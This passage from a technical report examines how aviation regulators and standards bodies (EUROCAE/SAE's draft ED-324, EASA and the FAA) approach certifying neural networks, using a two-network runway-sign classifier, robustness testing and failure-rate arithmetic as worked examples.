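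The system can produce a wrong output only if both networks make matching mistakes, so Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

They also treat the pictures as a form of requirement. Each picture is tagged with the airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways position, and a program counts how many pictures meet each written data requirement. This is a practical substitute for tracing code, but the data are thin. The requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways position, which makes 1,296 combinations. The published listing has 552 pictures, so at least 744 combinations have none. Only 48 pictures show snow. If the networks got all 48 right in a test, the lowest failure rate in snow that the result could support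 would be 6%.

Level C adds 23 objectives that bear on the networks. Dmitriev and colleagues count 14 as met directly, mostly through reviews and tests. They covered four more, on testing the executable code, by testing the network models instead. For the remaining five, they rely on the two-network architecture. (Their detailed analysis cites the architecture for only four. For the fifth, which concerns how parts of the code affect one another, they write that conventional analysis would work, but they did not carry it out.)

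These four objectives, which include tracing the design to the requirements and measuring how much of it the tests exercised, are the ones that networks fit worst. The level C argument therefore depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, and the study does not measure how often they do. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the boxes agreed on test pictures, then set the agreement threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. About 2% of pictures fall below the threshold on their fitted curve. This shows that the monitor seldom withholds an answer, but not that it catches shared errors. Both networks also follow the same data requirements, which list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night, so neither would have relevant training for a night picture.

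Dmitriev and colleagues leave the self-taxiing version to future work, and their argument would not cover it. The architecture lets each network be one level below the function it serves. A level B function would therefore need two level C networks, and the tracing and coverage objectives would apply to each separately. The engineers could not use the credit for having two networks to avoid those objectives, because they would already have used it to lower the level from B to C.

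This was a research exercise that used simulated pictures and left out the camera and the aircraft's computer. No regulator approved the result.

### The gaps that the industry listed

Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to use existing rules because they expected new ones to take years. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, had set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), reviews the existing standards for systems, software and hardware and examines whether they suit machine learning.

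Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise the gaps it identified. Their employers are Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, and Cofer also designed the safety monitors for Boeing's taxiing network. The gaps are:

- Existing standards do not allow for requirements that take the form of data, or for the uncertainty this brings.
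- Developers cannot capture requirements, trace them and describe the design in the usual way.
- Missing or unrepresentative training data can cause behaviour that nobody intended.
- Conventional testing is less likely to reveal such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to explain an output.
- Conventional systems that receive the output have to cope with its error rate.

The last of these problems is easy to overlook. Engineers normally design a braking computer on the assumption that a sensor either works or has failed. If the input comes from a network that is wrong about one picture in 100 even when it is working normally, they have to redesign the computer's logic too.

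### A draft standard for levels C and D

EUROCAE calls the committee's standard ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. The committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who proposed the fuel gauge network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control equipment. It applies only to networks that engineers train in advance on examples with known answers, and excludes any that learn in service. It leaves human factors and information security to later documents.

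The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them. For the runway signs, it could include both networks and the program that resizes the camera's pictures. Existing standards still apply to the whole aircraft system and to individual pieces of software and hardware, and the new one covers the layer in between. It follows the same W-shaped path as the CoDANN reports. Developers have to:

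1. write the constituent's requirements and decide how its parts fit together;
2. set quality criteria for the data, then collect, prepare and divide them;
3. design and train the model;
4. validate the requirements, by checking that they are correct and complete;
5. verify that the data, the data processing and the trained model meet them;
6. show that the model performs as well in its final form as it did after training, then develop the software and hardware under the existing standards.

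Each step has objectives, and the evidence needed to meet them depends on the assurance level. Engineers still begin with a conventional assessment of what a failure could do. If the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for those levels.

This limit is less restrictive for small aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that a failure that would be catastrophic on a large airliner, and so require level A, may require only level C on many small private aircraft. A landing aid like Daedalean's could therefore fall within the standard even if its failure could kill the people on board.

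In its presentation, the committee describes a deployed model as simply software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also states that safety in machine learning "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are compatible if the requirement itself gives a permitted error rate, because a model that stays within that rate is then correct. But the developers must then show that it does, which brings back the statistical problem that conventional software standards were designed to avoid.

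The standard is late. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report later gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The page also lists a June 2027 target for a set of worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

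### The European proposal

EASA also has to turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to maintain the current level of safety. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the proposal covers systems that learn from data and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

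The proposal is generic, and a second one, planned for 2026, would fit it into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's official plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules that may need changes, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to ground handling. The list of recent work that EASA prepared for a September 2026 conference did not include the second proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work lasting until 2027.

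The first proposal cites ED-324, an industry standard that is still in draft. Regulators have long relied on industry standards such as DO-178C, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried ED-324 would be finished too late for the new rules.

In its conference paper, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to how it shares work with people. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example with runway signs |
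|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a direct user or any link to decisions | Sorts recorded pictures of signs by airport |
| 1 | Assists a person | Shows the signs to the pilots |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Brakes while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | Taxis with nobody watching |

These are separate from assurance levels, so a network that only assists a pilot can still need a high assurance level if the pilot cannot easily notice a mistake.

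EASA's concept papers explain what evidence it expects. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03, which was open for comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) says Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated rules and facts.

The concept papers are not binding. EASA says in Issue 02 that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but that applicants can use it to prepare for certification. EASA can then apply the relevant parts to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant will meet the rules.

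Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA will not at first consider networks at level A or B, or lower a network's assurance level just because the network is one part of a larger system. The second restriction could be a problem for the runway sign classifier, whose networks drop from level C to level D. Dmitriev and colleagues could answer that they base the reduction on redundancy, which aviation has long accepted, but they would still need to show that the networks fail independently.

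### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. After meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, it published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the roadmap's seven principles, which include working within existing aviation processes, starting with low-risk uses, and relying on industry standards. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, and will approve only learned AI at first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility must stay with the people who design and build it.

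The roadmap contains no detailed certification rules. If existing rules do not fit a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's certification review item.

At later meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the development data;
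- behaviour, both inside and outside its operational design domain;
- expected error on new inputs;
- statistical confidence in its outputs;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data over the permitted range of inputs.

The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets each requirement. The FAA objects that the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the finished product. Zakrzewski took a similar view of the fuel gauge, but he had a table to compare the network with. Without such a reference, the applicant has to rely more on evidence about the data and the training.

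The two approaches overlap, because ED-324 also requires developers to test the finished model, and one of the FAA's six characteristics concerns the data. EASA also prefers applicants not to rely on their training software, and requires them to qualify it (prove that it is dependable) only if they use it as evidence that the model is safe.

### From a word to a test

The robustness objective shows how much work it takes to get from the text of a rule to acceptable evidence. EASA wants a network to tolerate noise and small changes in its input, and to behave acceptably in adverse conditions. According to Christensen and colleagues' description of the objectives in the concept paper, the evidence must cover the whole operational design domain, including unusual cases.

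Engineers first have to decide which changes the network must tolerate. For a runway sign, these might include fog, blur, dirt on the sign and changes in brightness. They then need to set a numerical requirement for each. A hypothetical requirement for brightness might be that a change of up to 20% in either direction alters the reported sign in at most one picture in 1,000.

A test could take pictures of 3,000 different signs and alter the brightness of each in small steps. If none of the network's answers change, the failure-free testing formula supports the requirement with 95% confidence. The 552 pictures in the published listing would support only a maximum failure rate of about one in 180, even if they all showed different signs.

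Testing brightness in steps leaves gaps between the steps, which formal verification can close. If every pixel changes by the same percentage, a single number describes the change, and a verifier can try to prove that no value from −20% to 20% alters the network's answer. This is much easier than letting every pixel vary separately, though a 50-layer network may still be too large to verify. Each proof covers every brightness in that range for only one picture, so engineers still need a representative sample of pictures.

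The FAA's term "sensitivity" leads to a similar calculation. Suppose the correct sign's score is 0.3 above the next highest, and a 1% change in brightness can reduce this lead by at most 0.01. Any brightness change of less than 30% then leaves the answer the same. As with Zakrzewski's grid method, the difficulty is calculating a limit that holds everywhere and is not too pessimistic.

Engineers would repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer and add a monitor to detect pictures outside the permitted range. A program can alter brightness exactly, but fog and dirt are harder to simulate. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and dirt can cover one letter of a sign and turn it into a different, valid sign. To test these conditions, engineers need real pictures or a simulator that they can show to be realistic.

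The objective also includes no explanation of why 20% or one in 1,000 would be enough. The applicant proposes such figures and the regulator accepts or rejects them. To make this less arbitrary, EASA managed a two-year research project called MLEAP. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied practical ways to show that a model generalises and is robust, and that its data are complete. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* starts from the position that "more adequate approaches need to be developed" before people can trust such systems in critical situations.

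### Cost, safety levels and failure rates

Uncertainty about the evidence also raises costs for manufacturers. A company that sells the same system in Europe and the United States may have to satisfy a European list of objectives and an American list of product characteristics. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of duplicate certification would probably rule out machine learning altogether. They ask the regulators to adopt a common standard, accept each other's findings, run joint pilot projects and publish their expectations for common uses.

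The critics who find the evidence requirements unclear work for employers that would benefit from cheaper certification, but their complaint is fair. To meet one EASA objective, an applicant must provide a quantified limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data. Daedalean's landing system showed that such limits are hard to obtain for a large network. An applicant could spend years collecting data without knowing whether EASA will accept the result.

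EUROCAE reports that many newcomers find even DO-178C abstract and hard to turn into engineering work, which adds to the problems small companies face. Another of its groups is drafting a simpler software standard for lower-risk aircraft, and that standard may also cover AI.

EASA holds that the "introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations", but it accepts that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. For example, a developer may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone independently checks everything it produces. The regulators' caution is reasonable, since a fault in a certified product would be present in every aircraft that carries the product. But applicants also need a way to demonstrate the existing level of safety, which EASA's position does not provide.

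Littlewood and Strigini raised a more basic objection to DO-178 in 1993, which is that completing a list of process objectives does not show that failures are rare. Christensen and colleagues make a related point about networks, that no finite set of tests can establish correctness over a large range of inputs. Their safety nets solve this by checking a network against a complete table, but no such table exists for runway signs.

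Level C allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. If an aircraft passes ten holding signs per flight hour, the runway sign classifier may fail dangerously at no more than one sign in a million. Demonstrating this by testing would take three million different signs without a failure. A requirement of one error in 1,000 would already be demanding to test, yet it is 1,000 times too lax. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the pilots should also see the sign, but taking credit for the pilots as a safeguard needs evidence too.

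Nobody tests conventional level C software for 300,000 hours either, so supporters of the new standards can fairly object to demanding it only of networks. However, conventional development has a long service record and produces code that people can read, and learning assurance has neither advantage. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method with no completed projects an even chance of success, but only because there is no evidence either way. Starting at levels D and C is therefore sensible, provided that someone records how often the first systems fail, since those records would be the first real evidence on whether the process works.

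*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on three years of research up to September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### What regulators have approved

The clearest American precedent is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function that is only level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can meet the agency's requirements.

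Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can certify a network. It is a useful precedent, but an issue paper records an agreement about method, and a company still has to apply that method to a product. The task also resembles the fuel gauge, because engineers can run the original algorithm on the ground and compare its outputs with the network's.

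In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Searches found no record that EASA granted them. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 describes AI assistance for aircrew as something people are already exploring and mentions no approved system. Searches also found no neural network that either regulator had approved for a function at level C or above.
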